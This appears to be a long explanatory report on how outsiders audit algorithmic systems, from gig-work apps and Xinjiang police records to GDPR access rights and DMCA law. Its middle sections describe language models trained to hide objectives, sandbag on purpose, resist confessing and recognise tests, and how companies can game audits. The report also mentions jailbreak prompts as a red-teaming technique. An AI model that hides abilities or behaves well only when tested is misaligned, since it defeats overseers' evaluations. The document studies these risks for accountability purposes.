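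Two people may be able to detect a bouncer's false explanation when one person can't. If the bouncer turns one person away, citing white shoes, but admits another person in white shoes, the explanation was false. Le Merrer and Trédan use the term "incoherent pair" for two inputs that have the same legitimate characteristics but receive different decisions. Any service that discriminates must produce at least one such pair, but finding one could take a very long search.

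Researchers trained 30 small neural networks on a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers, then changed customers' sensitive details and kept everything else the same. Changing employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreigner status together altered the credit decision in 4.25 per cent of cases, while changing only sex and marital status altered it in 0.27 per cent.

If each pair has probability p of exposing a lie, the number of pairs needed for a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one is:

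n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

This gives about 106 pairs when all four details change, and about 1,700 when only sex and marital status change. Le Merrer and Trédan report 160 and 2,555 pairs for 99 per cent confidence, but those numbers correspond to 99.9 per cent.

One customer could not submit that many credit applications, though a consumer group might collect them from its members. The group would need to know every legitimate characteristic the service uses. Otherwise, two customers who look the same to the group may differ in a detail only the company can see, and different decisions would prove nothing. When Glovo blamed a technical error for a courier's missing account, the courier faced the same difficulty.

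### Platforms that answer auditors differently

A company can also manipulate the decisions it shows an auditor. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public Ad Library, which Japanese regulators had been using to look for scams. According to Reuters, Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names the regulators searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators then saw fewer scam advertisements, although Meta had not adopted a more expensive system for checking advertisers everywhere.

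Manipulating a small audit can take very few changes. Suppose that a regulator sends a lending model n queries and compares how often it approves two groups. If the true gap between the groups is d and the regulator tolerates a gap of ε, the smallest number of answers the company has to change is at least:

m = (|d| − ε) × n_min

Here n_min is the number of queries about the smaller group. With 400 queries split equally and a gap one percentage point over the limit, the company needs to change only two answers.

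Auditors can defend themselves with canaries, queries to which they already know the real answer. They might have obtained it by sending the same query earlier as an ordinary customer. If the audit includes k canaries, the chance of catching the company is:

P = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

The number q is the probability that the company can't distinguish a canary from the other queries. Even if q is 1, 20 canaries have only about a 10 per cent chance of exposing two changed answers out of 400. The chance rises to about 64 per cent if the company has to change 20 answers to hide a gap ten points over the limit, so canaries are much better at exposing large lies than small ones.

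Godinot and colleagues propose making the company answer a much larger set of questions, using cryptography to hide which ones the auditor will count. The company then has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing, so it is more likely to get caught. The method doesn't require changing the model, but it does require the company to take part, so it suits a regulator with legal powers better than a newsroom.

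An auditor can also check a company's answers against independent knowledge of what they should be. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that this offers no protection if the company knows exactly what knowledge the auditor will use. If any set of answers would look both fair and plausible to the auditor, the company can find and submit it. An audit that relies on a well-known public dataset is therefore easy to defeat.

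A private dataset helps an auditor, but it does not always expose all the unfairness. The team simulated audits of models that predicted employment from US census data and models that recognised features in celebrity photos. Companies could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. For a model that recognised smiles, the gap a company could hide fell towards zero as the number of queries increased from 100 to 5,000. In the three other cases the team plotted, some unfairness remained hidden however many queries the auditor sent. False answers stand out in smile recognition because the task is easy and honest models make few mistakes. On tasks where honest models often make mistakes, a dishonest company can pass off its false answers as errors.

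These simulations assume the worst case for the auditor, in which the company receives all the audit questions together and knows they come from an auditor. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that regulators currently have to notify platforms before an audit. Journalists and unions usually don't, which gives them an advantage. Citizen Lab tested WeChat through ordinary accounts, and Tencent had no obvious reason to treat those accounts differently. Outsiders' recordings, such as those of the Glovo app's traffic, could later serve as a regulator's canaries.

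Testing without notice still fails if the questions reveal the auditor, as the regulators' searches did in Japan. Publishing an audit's rules in advance can also let a platform pass without reducing harm. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) models a recommendation platform that knows the scoring method and the pass mark, and so can replace one version of a harmful post with another that scores better. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a platform that recruits one of several auditors to submit false results, and proposes that the honest ones check each auditor's reports against that auditor's past record.

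Secure hardware could keep the test questions secret, which could prevent a company from training its model on them. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a trial in which the UK's AI Safety Institute tested a model supplied by Anthropic without either side seeing the other's private material. The hardware certified that it had run only the code both had approved. The trial used an old public model, GPT-2, and public questions, so neither side had real secrets to protect. Beers and Toner say a future version could also protect against a company swapping the model after the audit.

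### Auditing games

While the theorems describe what an ideal opponent could do, auditing games test what real investigators can find. In these games, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and others try to discover it without being told what it is.

In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a language model that secretly pursued high scores from the system that graded its answers. Three teams found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team limited to the API failed. This supports Casper and colleagues, but one team's failure is limited evidence. The game also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

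Investigators did worse in a second game. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities, which could make a dangerous model look safe. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and the other team had to identify which ones. That team classified only one of the five correctly in the first phase and two in the second, when it could also train the models.

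The investigators could examine the models' internal activity from the start, so black-box access alone doesn't explain their failure. Tools for detecting deception from inside the models correctly flagged one that was underperforming, but also wrongly flagged honest ones. The most useful method was to train each model on a single correct answer. This restored the full performance of every model that had been holding back, but it also improved some of the honest ones, so an improvement did not prove deception. The game involved only five models and one team of investigators, which is too few to provide reliable error rates.

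### AuditBench and the value of inside access

Human investigators can't repeat a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent and gave it many more models to investigate. AuditBench has 56 models built on Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The team trained each behaviour into models in two ways, then used two methods, one more thorough than the other, to train the models not to confess.

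The agent, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. The team gave it one additional tool at a time and ran it 16 times on each model. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Type of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
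| Chat and automated text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated generation of users' messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated control of a reply's first words | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Chat and transcripts from an existing audit tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Chat and changing the model's activity to make it more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools all used a second language model to write many varied prompts, and none of them needed the weights. White-box tools helped with the easiest models, averaging a success rate of 46.9 per cent, against 40.2 per cent for chat alone. With models trained more thoroughly against confessing, these tools made the agent slightly worse on average. No tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points with the hardest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then had the more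 thorough training.

The result seems to contradict the game by Marks and colleagues, in which the API team failed. The agent's poor use of its tools partly explains the difference. In two-thirds of the runs where the basic version of text completion was available, the agent never tried it. In another case, the agent was investigating a model that cheated on programming tests. A white-box tool found internal features related to competitive programming, a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Skilled people, or a more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5, might get more from the same evidence.

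Another reason is that AuditBench's black-box tools give more access than most outsiders have. A consumer app doesn't normally let users write the start of the chatbot's reply, or have the model write the user's next message. A journalist with an ordinary account has access closer to that of the chat-only agent, and even that agent could set the system prompt. The relevant success rate for the journalist is therefore 35.5 per cent or less, rather than 58 per cent.

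Goyal and colleagues studied when inside access matters by training small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks. They varied the auditors' size, the number of queries and the parts of the audited model that the auditors could see.

The first task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for reasonably large auditor networks, while more access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap between the groups is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

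In the second task, a developer sometimes replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different question. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditors on a scale where 0.5 meant guessing and 1 meant perfect detection. Auditors that saw only the final yes or no scored about 0.5, however many queries they had. Access to the model's raw score and its internal layers improved detection. Both tasks used small artificial models with five inputs, so the numbers may not apply to commercial systems.

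The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. With 3,000 example conversations but no internal access, auditors averaged 0.90. With access to one internal layer and only 100 conversations, they averaged 0.92, and with that layer and all 3,000 conversations, they averaged 0.98. But when fully equipped auditors were tested on kinds of lies they had not trained on, their average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, greater access made detection worse, perhaps because the auditors had learned details specific to their training examples.

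The studies agree that outsiders can measure average treatment well without seeing inside a model, and that a deliberately hidden behaviour is hard to find even with the weights. They differ on how much the weights help, partly because they set different tasks. Goyal and colleagues' auditors had labelled examples of the fault they were looking for, and internal activity helped them recognise it. AuditBench's agent had to work out what the fault was, and raw internal data gave it a great many leads. An investigator who already suspects a particular fault therefore has a stronger case for requesting the weights than one searching for any fault.

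### Products that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently when tested. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagen models emitted far more nitrogen oxides than American law allowed, in one case up to about 35 times the limit, although both had met the standard in the laboratory. Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015.

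The road measurements established the discrepancy but not its cause, since hills, weather or a faulty part might have explained some of it. Contag and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, found the mechanism by analysing the firmware, the software stored in the cars' engine controllers. The firmware compared the distance a car had travelled over time with the pattern of official tests. When the driving stopped matching, it switched to settings that produced more pollution. They then checked about 900 versions of engine firmware and found a possible mechanism of this kind in more than 400.

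Taylor and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025, including one by Anthropic, as evidence that leading language models can be aware of being evaluated and behave differently when they are. Sheshadri and colleagues list evaluation awareness among the behaviours that researchers have trained into models for study. A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but its good behaviour in an obvious test is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

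Volkswagen's engineers wrote the test-detection rule into the software, but a language model may learn such a rule in training without any developer intending it. Taylor and colleagues warn that poorly designed safety training could lead a model to hide abilities that its developers meant to remove. Finding that a chatbot behaves better when tested is therefore not enough to accuse its developer of fraud.

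To check whether a chatbot behaves differently when tested, an investigator can rewrite the test questions to resemble ordinary conversations and send them from ordinary accounts. If the chatbot then gives more harmful answers, something about the original test affected its behaviour. The investigator still won't know what it was, because the realistic wording may have changed the difficulty of the questions as well as making them look less like a test.

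Decompiling the chatbot's app can't settle this the way Contag and colleagues' firmware analysis did. The engine controller contained both the rule and the instructions for carrying it out, but a chatbot's app usually doesn't contain the model. Decompiling the app might reveal a crude rule, such as a label that marks certain accounts as testers, but not a rule that the model learned. Even if the model runs on the user's phone, its weights are a long list of numbers, and no single line of code corresponds to "behave well during a test".

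Some chatbots show their reasoning, which might mention that a question looks like a test. Reading this reasoning may become less useful as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team considers it increasingly urgent to monitor models' internal activity directly. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model unless the company lets them.

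## Leaks, access requests and inspections

Outsiders who can't learn from a system's behaviour how its operator uses data or what happens to the people concerned may still find out from the operator's records. A source can leak the records, people can request the data held about them, or an authority can inspect the system.

### Leaked records from Xinjiang

Human Rights Watch's study of the IJOP police app in Xinjiang showed what officers had to record, but the app's code contained no real people's names. Radio Free Asia obtained a spreadsheet titled "List of IJOP Trainees" from an anonymous source in Xinjiang in late 2018 and gave it to Human Rights Watch in August 2020. Human Rights Watch's *China big data program targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) calls it the Aksu List, after the prefecture it appears to come from. The list covers more than 2,000 people held in "political education"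 camps. Its columns include each person's detention date, the batch in which the IJOP picked them out, and the reason, usually in a sentence or two.

One entry concerns a woman Human Rights Watch calls Ms T. Officials recorded that the platform had flagged her for "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and they noted the length of the calls to the second. Human Rights Watch rang the number and reached Ms T's sister, who said that police had interrogated Ms T at about the time of the recorded detention and had asked her specifically about this sister.

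This is evidence that the system affected someone, the last of the six claims that link code to a harmed person. The app could not have supplied this evidence. Its code showed that headquarters could alert an officer to a person, but not what data had triggered a real alert or where the person ended up.

The code and the list also support each other. The app's menus include people who went on the hajj without state permission, used virtual private networks or went "off-grid", and officials gave all three as reasons for detaining people on the list. These menu options, which might have gone unused, therefore matched real grounds for detention. The match also makes the list more credible. If Radio Free Asia's date is right, its source sent the list months before Human Rights Watch published its analysis of the code, so a forger could not have copied the categories from that analysis.

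Human Rights Watch checked the list in other ways. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 names as those of close relatives. Of 27 Chinese mobile numbers, 14 had WeChat accounts, most of which seemed to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. Human Rights Watch also searched published court verdicts for 20 people whose crimes were listed and found nothing, though the verdict database is far from complete.

The recorded reasons may not always be the real ones. An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that local areas had arrest quotas, and that officers began detaining people at random and accusing them of extremism. An officer with a quota could have cited a flag to justify a decision already made. The same official said colleagues later rushed their checks by asking leading questions, then recorded in the app's form that everything was fine. Some of the platform's data was therefore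 unreliable, and nobody could have discovered this by analysing the form.

Because the Aksu List covers only detainees, it can't show how often a flag led to a camp. The documents behind *China Cables*, a 2019 investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), include secret bulletins about the platform. The Irish Times' *China Cables* attributes these bulletins to top Communist Party security officials. In one bulletin, officials reported that the platform had flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. They reported sending 15,683 of them, nearly two-thirds, to "education and training" and placing another 706 in criminal detention. These are the authorities' own figures, and the proportion may have been different in other weeks.

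Another bulletin contained orders to investigate more than 40,000 users of Zapya, a file-sharing app, and to send to "concentrated training" anyone officials could not clear of suspicion. Cases in the Aksu List, a separate leak, fit these orders. They include people detained for using Zapya and a man sent to a camp because suspicion of him "cannot be eliminated".

Investigators can't choose what a source leaks, and they often can't publish all of it. Human Rights Watch withheld the list's precise location and dates to protect its source. As a result, other researchers have less to check than they did with the border app BXAQ, which Motherboard posted online.

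### The right to one's own data

European law gives people a safer way to get records. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them, and ask why it uses the data, where the data came from and who receives it. The organisation normally has a month to reply and can't charge unless the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. Article 20 adds a right to receive some of the data in a machine-readable form. People in the UK have similar rights.

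Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. A person subject to such decisions can ask the organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained this phrase in February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's summary of the judgment, says that a company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to keep part of the answer secret must give that part to a regulator or court, which decides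 what the person may see.

Even so, a person can't check such an answer without comparing their case with other people's, as Le Merrer and Trédan showed. Companies also don't always comply with access requests, as the banned Glovo courier's lawyer found. Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber in France from 2015 to 2019, asked the company for all its data about him. In Swissinfo's *Uber drivers' fight against algorithms runs through Switzerland*, he says Uber refused his requests or met them only in part.

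Workers who can afford to sue may get more information. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in April 2023 that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining its algorithmic decisions. In October, after Uber failed to comply, it was ordered to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

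### What Uber drivers' records showed

Pooling the records of a few hundred drivers can reveal patterns in how a company treats its workforce that are hard to see in one driver's records. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed the records of 258 Uber drivers in the UK, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The drivers had authorised Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit group that campaigns for gig workers, to request their data.

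The team wanted to know what had changed after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in early 2023. Before that, Uber kept a fixed 25 per cent of each fare. Now it sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers can't see in the app what a passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask. Decompiling the app or analysing its traffic would not reveal the fare, because Uber never sends it to the driver's phone, but Uber's replies to the access requests included it.

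Each reply contained 40 to 45 files with no common trip number, so the team matched payments to trips by their times. It checked with drivers that a field called "original fare" held the price the passenger had paid. For about a year from February 2022, the field seemed to hold something else, so the team excluded that period from its analysis of Uber's share.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
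|---|---|---|
| Average hourly pay, including time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Average hourly pay, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |

The pay figures compare inflation-adjusted pay in the year before the change with pay in the year after, and don't deduct drivers' costs such as fuel. Uber's mean share stayed the same because it took more than half the fare on some trips but paid the driver more than the passenger had paid on others. It tended to take the largest shares of the most expensive fares. Binns and colleagues calculate that the amount left for Uber per driver-hour, before its other costs, rose by 38 per cent from its level in 2020 to early 2022.

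Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The group's average hourly earnings fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than that for all drivers, but their own figures show it is smaller, perhaps because they adjusted only the overall figures for inflation.

The evidence that pay became unpredictable is weaker. The team trained models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 details, such as distance and time of day. It measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2022 trips failed completely on 2023 trips, and the team concluded that drivers' experience had lost much of its value. Yet a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 trips, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024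 trips. If dynamic pricing had made all earlier experience useless, these models should have failed too. The way Uber recorded its data in 2022 may explain part of the 2022 model's failure.

The drivers volunteered from among about 100,000 in the UK, and those unhappy with Uber may have been more likely to sign up. Binns and colleagues also say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay, because passenger demand and the number of drivers were changing at the same time. The finding about Uber's share is firmer, since the team calculated it from the fare and payment for each trip.

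BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* reports that Uber called some of the claims "totally false" and said it did not recognise the figures. The company said that drivers see their potential earnings before they accept a trip, and that its average share had been stable for several years. The unchanged mean supports the point about its share, but is consistent with the finding that Uber now takes more from a typical trip. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) includes a longer statement, in which Uber added that UK drivers had earned over £1 billion in the first quarter of 2025, up from a year earlier. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer.

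Worker Info Exchange's international arm has since sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries. It argues that Uber's pay and work allocation systems make automated decisions that breach Article 22. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026) reports that the group commissioned the consultancy Oxera to estimate drivers' losses using their data. Oxera estimated average losses of £5,300 a year for affected UK drivers since 2021, and €7,500 a year for affected Dutch drivers since 2022. The UK estimate starts about two years before the change that Binns and colleagues studied, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Uber has categorically rejected the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026).

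Research like this may become harder because the European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi warns in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that companies could refuse, delay or charge for an access request on the ground that its purpose was not exclusively data protection. A driver who wants to check their pay could face that objection. Turki reports in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) that a European Trade Union Institute study also found that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. The EU's member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

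### Inspectors and journalists with inside access

Drivers' records can show that Uber closed an account, but not necessarily whether a person made the decision. In 2020 a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. In August 2026 it fined Uber almost €825 million.

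CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. The finding established what the software did and how it affected people, since a blocked driver could not earn money through Uber. But reaching it took six years, and the decisions dated from 2020 to 2022. Uber plans to appeal. According to Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026), Uber told Reuters that people now review such cases and that it no longer permanently closes accounts by automated means alone.

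Journalists have also occasionally gained inside access. From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud and investigated some of those with the highest scores. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the model file, its code and the training data, partly through freedom-of-information requests. It published its findings with WIRED in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

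The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' opinions. With the file on their own computers, the journalists could invent a welfare recipient, alter one detail and see how the score changed, as often as they liked. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise the score. Real recipients could not have run this experiment, because they didn't see their scores and couldn't apply again as someone of a different sex.

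An outside tester with unlimited queries might have found those effects, but not some of the reasons for them. The code showed that the city had recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, not what it said, so the model treated praise and criticism alike. With the training data, from 12,707 past investigations, the journalists could also check whom the model had learned from. Some groups, such as young people, had too few cases for reliable predictions. An outsider who could only send queries would have received a score for a young person with no sign of how little evidence it was based on.

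Even with this access, the journalists could not see what happened after the model produced a score, and had to interview welfare recipients to learn what a fraud investigation was like. Rotterdam had also already stopped using the model, and it released much more than other authorities that Lighthouse Reports approached.

### New powers in European law

The EU's Platform Work Directive requires companies like Glovo and Uber to tell workers and their representatives which automated systems they use, the main factors in each system's decisions, and the weight of each factor. Investigators have had to find this kind of information for themselves, and only an inspection revealed the weights in Glovo's excellence score. The directive also forbids platforms to collect personal data while a worker is neither working nor offering to work, and requires a human to decide whether to suspend or close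 an account.

Workers' representatives can bring in an expert of their choice when a platform consults them about these systems. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's reasonable costs. That could fund technical work that unions now need grants for, although the directive does not give the expert a general right of access to the code or the model.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Workers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that missed the deadline, they still depend mainly on the GDPR and existing employment law.

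Binns and colleagues mention Article 40 of the Digital Services Act as an alternative to collecting access requests one by one. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for access to these companies' internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data safe. Their project must concern systemic risks, such as threats to children or elections. The company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security problem.

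Such data could greatly improve studies like the one on advertising shown to teenagers on TikTok, which relied on a few test accounts, because TikTok's records cover millions of real users. Researchers would have to trust the company to supply complete records, but they could compare them with results from their own test accounts.

Article 40 also lets a wider group, including researchers at non-profit organisations, study data that is already public on a platform. Companies have resisted even this access, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing it. The article does not cover delivery apps with too few users or small operators like those behind the hidden deepfake tools.

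The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission inspect general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers and, if those are not enough, evaluate a model itself. It can request access through the API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

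Journalists and campaign groups can't use these powers themselves, but their findings could give the Commission a reason to act. A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert it to a suspected risk.

### Testing a model without receiving it

Developers have some good reasons not to hand over a model. A copy could leak to a competitor, and the training data may contain personal information. Privacy-enhancing technologies could let an outsider run tests without receiving the model or the data.

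Beers and Toner describe software for this from the non-profit OpenMined. The company first gives the investigator a description of the material, or an artificial sample in the same format. The investigator uses it to write a test, and the company checks that the code would not extract anything confidential. The company then runs the test on the real model or data and returns only the agreed result, such as an error rate for each group of users. Researchers have used this method to study recommendation algorithms on social media.

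In this arrangement, the company can see the test questions and could prepare for them. Secure hardware can hide the questions from the company and the model from the investigator, as in the UK trial with GPT-2.

An investigator also needs to know that the model under test is the one the public uses. To show this, the company can publish a cryptographic commitment, a value that ties it to a particular set of weights without revealing them. It can then attach a zero-knowledge proof to an answer, which shows that those weights produced it and discloses nothing else about them. If customers' answers came with the same proof, the company could not show auditors a different model without being caught. But generating a proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, so the method is impractical for the largest models.

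These methods suit investigators who already know what to test. Lighthouse Reports could have measured the effect of a person's sex on Rotterdam's scores this way, without taking a copy of the model. It would have been less likely to discover how the city handled caseworkers' comments, which it learned by reading the code. The company also has to approve each test, so it can refuse one that might embarrass it unless a regulator or court can overrule the refusal.

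## What the law permits investigators to do

An operator's duty to hand over data does not give anyone permission to reverse engineer its product. Investigators who do so have to rely on copyright, computer crime, contract and trade secret law, which legislators mostly wrote with pirates, intruders and competitors in mind. In an article EDRi published after the Glovo case, Reversing.Works asked for specific legal protection for this work.

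The legal risk depends on what investigators do and where they do it. Decompiling an app to look for surveillance is easier to defend in the United States than in the European Union, but companies in the EU have less power to use contracts to forbid users from studying an app.

### Copying and decompiling an app

Downloading an app's package and decompiling it both create copies of a copyrighted program. American law excuses some copying as fair use. In Sega v. Accolade (1992), a federal appeals court held that Accolade could decompile Sega's code to make compatible games, because it had a legitimate reason and no other way to reach the parts that copyright does not protect. The court's reasoning is broad enough to give a good argument to an investigator checking whether an app tracks workers off shift, but the argument could still fail because courts decide fair use case by case.

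The EU has no general fair use rule. Its Software Directive (2009) instead lets anyone with the right to use a copy of a program "observe, study or test" how it works while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing it as they are entitled to. A contract can't override this permission. Priori's 48-hour recording of the Glovo app fits this description well. A copy from an anonymous source, like the IJOP police app, fits less well because the investigator may have no right to use it.

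Decompiling needs a separate justification in the EU. The directive allows it when it is indispensable for making an independently created program work with the original one, and it forbids using the results for other purposes. This exception does not cover an investigator who decompiles an app to find out whether it spies on couriers.

The EU's Court of Justice held in Top System v Belgian State (2021) that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation, without meeting the conditions about compatibility. Selor, the Belgian government's recruitment agency, had decompiled a program from its supplier, Top System, to disable a faulty function. The purchaser may decompile only as much as the correction requires and must respect any contract terms on how to make corrections, but the contract can't prohibit corrections altogether.

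The judgment helps people who want to repair software more than people who want to expose it. A courier who decompiled an app to stop it from sending locations at night could argue that the tracking was an error, though the company could reply that the program was working as designed. A journalist who only reads the code has a weaker argument because they aren't correcting anything.

### Digital locks and section 1201

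In the United States, fair use may not protect an investigator who has to break a digital lock to get to a copyrighted work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024) explains that, with some exceptions, Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans people from bypassing a lock that controls access to such a work. An investigator can therefore break this law even if their later use of the work is lawful.

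Many Android apps raise no such problem. In Quarkslab's survey, most apps that used a protection product had little beyond renamed code, and a renamed function is hard to describe as a lock when anyone can still read it. By contrast, an investigator who unpacks an encrypted app, or extracts the key to an on-device model, is much closer to what section 1201 prohibits. The company would still have to show that the lock protects a copyrighted work, and it is unclear whether a trained model's weights qualify, since a computer generates them automatically.

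Congress wrote some permanent exemptions into the law, including one for making compatible programs and a narrow one for disabling the undisclosed collection of personal data. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

One of the temporary exemptions covers good-faith security research. It applies to programs on a device that the researcher has lawfully acquired, or on somebody else's computer if its owner or operator agrees. The researcher must be testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, such as an app sending passwords without encryption. They must also work in a setting designed to avoid harm and use the results mainly to improve security or safety. An app that ranks couriers unfairly may have no security flaw, so someone who breaks a digital lock to study its ranking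 can't count on this exemption.

### The refusal of an exemption for AI research

In *Exemption for Security Research Pertaining to Generative AI Bias*, Weiss asked the Copyright Office for an exemption covering research into biases in generative AI. The proposal later changed to cover research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Hacking Exemption Strongly Opposed by Tech, Publishing Groups* (2024), opponents included the Motion Picture Association and the App Association, and objectors warned of piracy, more cyberattacks and weaker incentives to innovate. The transcript of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024) lists HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting software flaws, and AACS LA, which licenses the copy protection on Blu-ray discs.

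NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported an exemption. The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against it in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress adopted all of her recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Perlmutter accepted that trustworthy AI was important but found that the harm to researchers came "from third-party control of online platforms", not from section 1201. Perlmutter suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with it. In IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said that the decision was not a comment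 on the merits of the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

The reasoning is sound within its limits, since a chatbot company can close a researcher's account whether or not the researcher has an exemption from copyright law. It also helps researchers in one respect. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that, in the Office's view, several common techniques do not violate section 1201 by themselves, including jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get past a model's safeguards, and opening a new account after the company has closed the old one. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* notes that researchers sometimes have to open new accounts or use proxy servers to continue their work.

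A court could still disagree with the Office, and the Office's view does not apply to contract or hacking law. It is also little help to someone who breaks encryption to reach a model inside an app.

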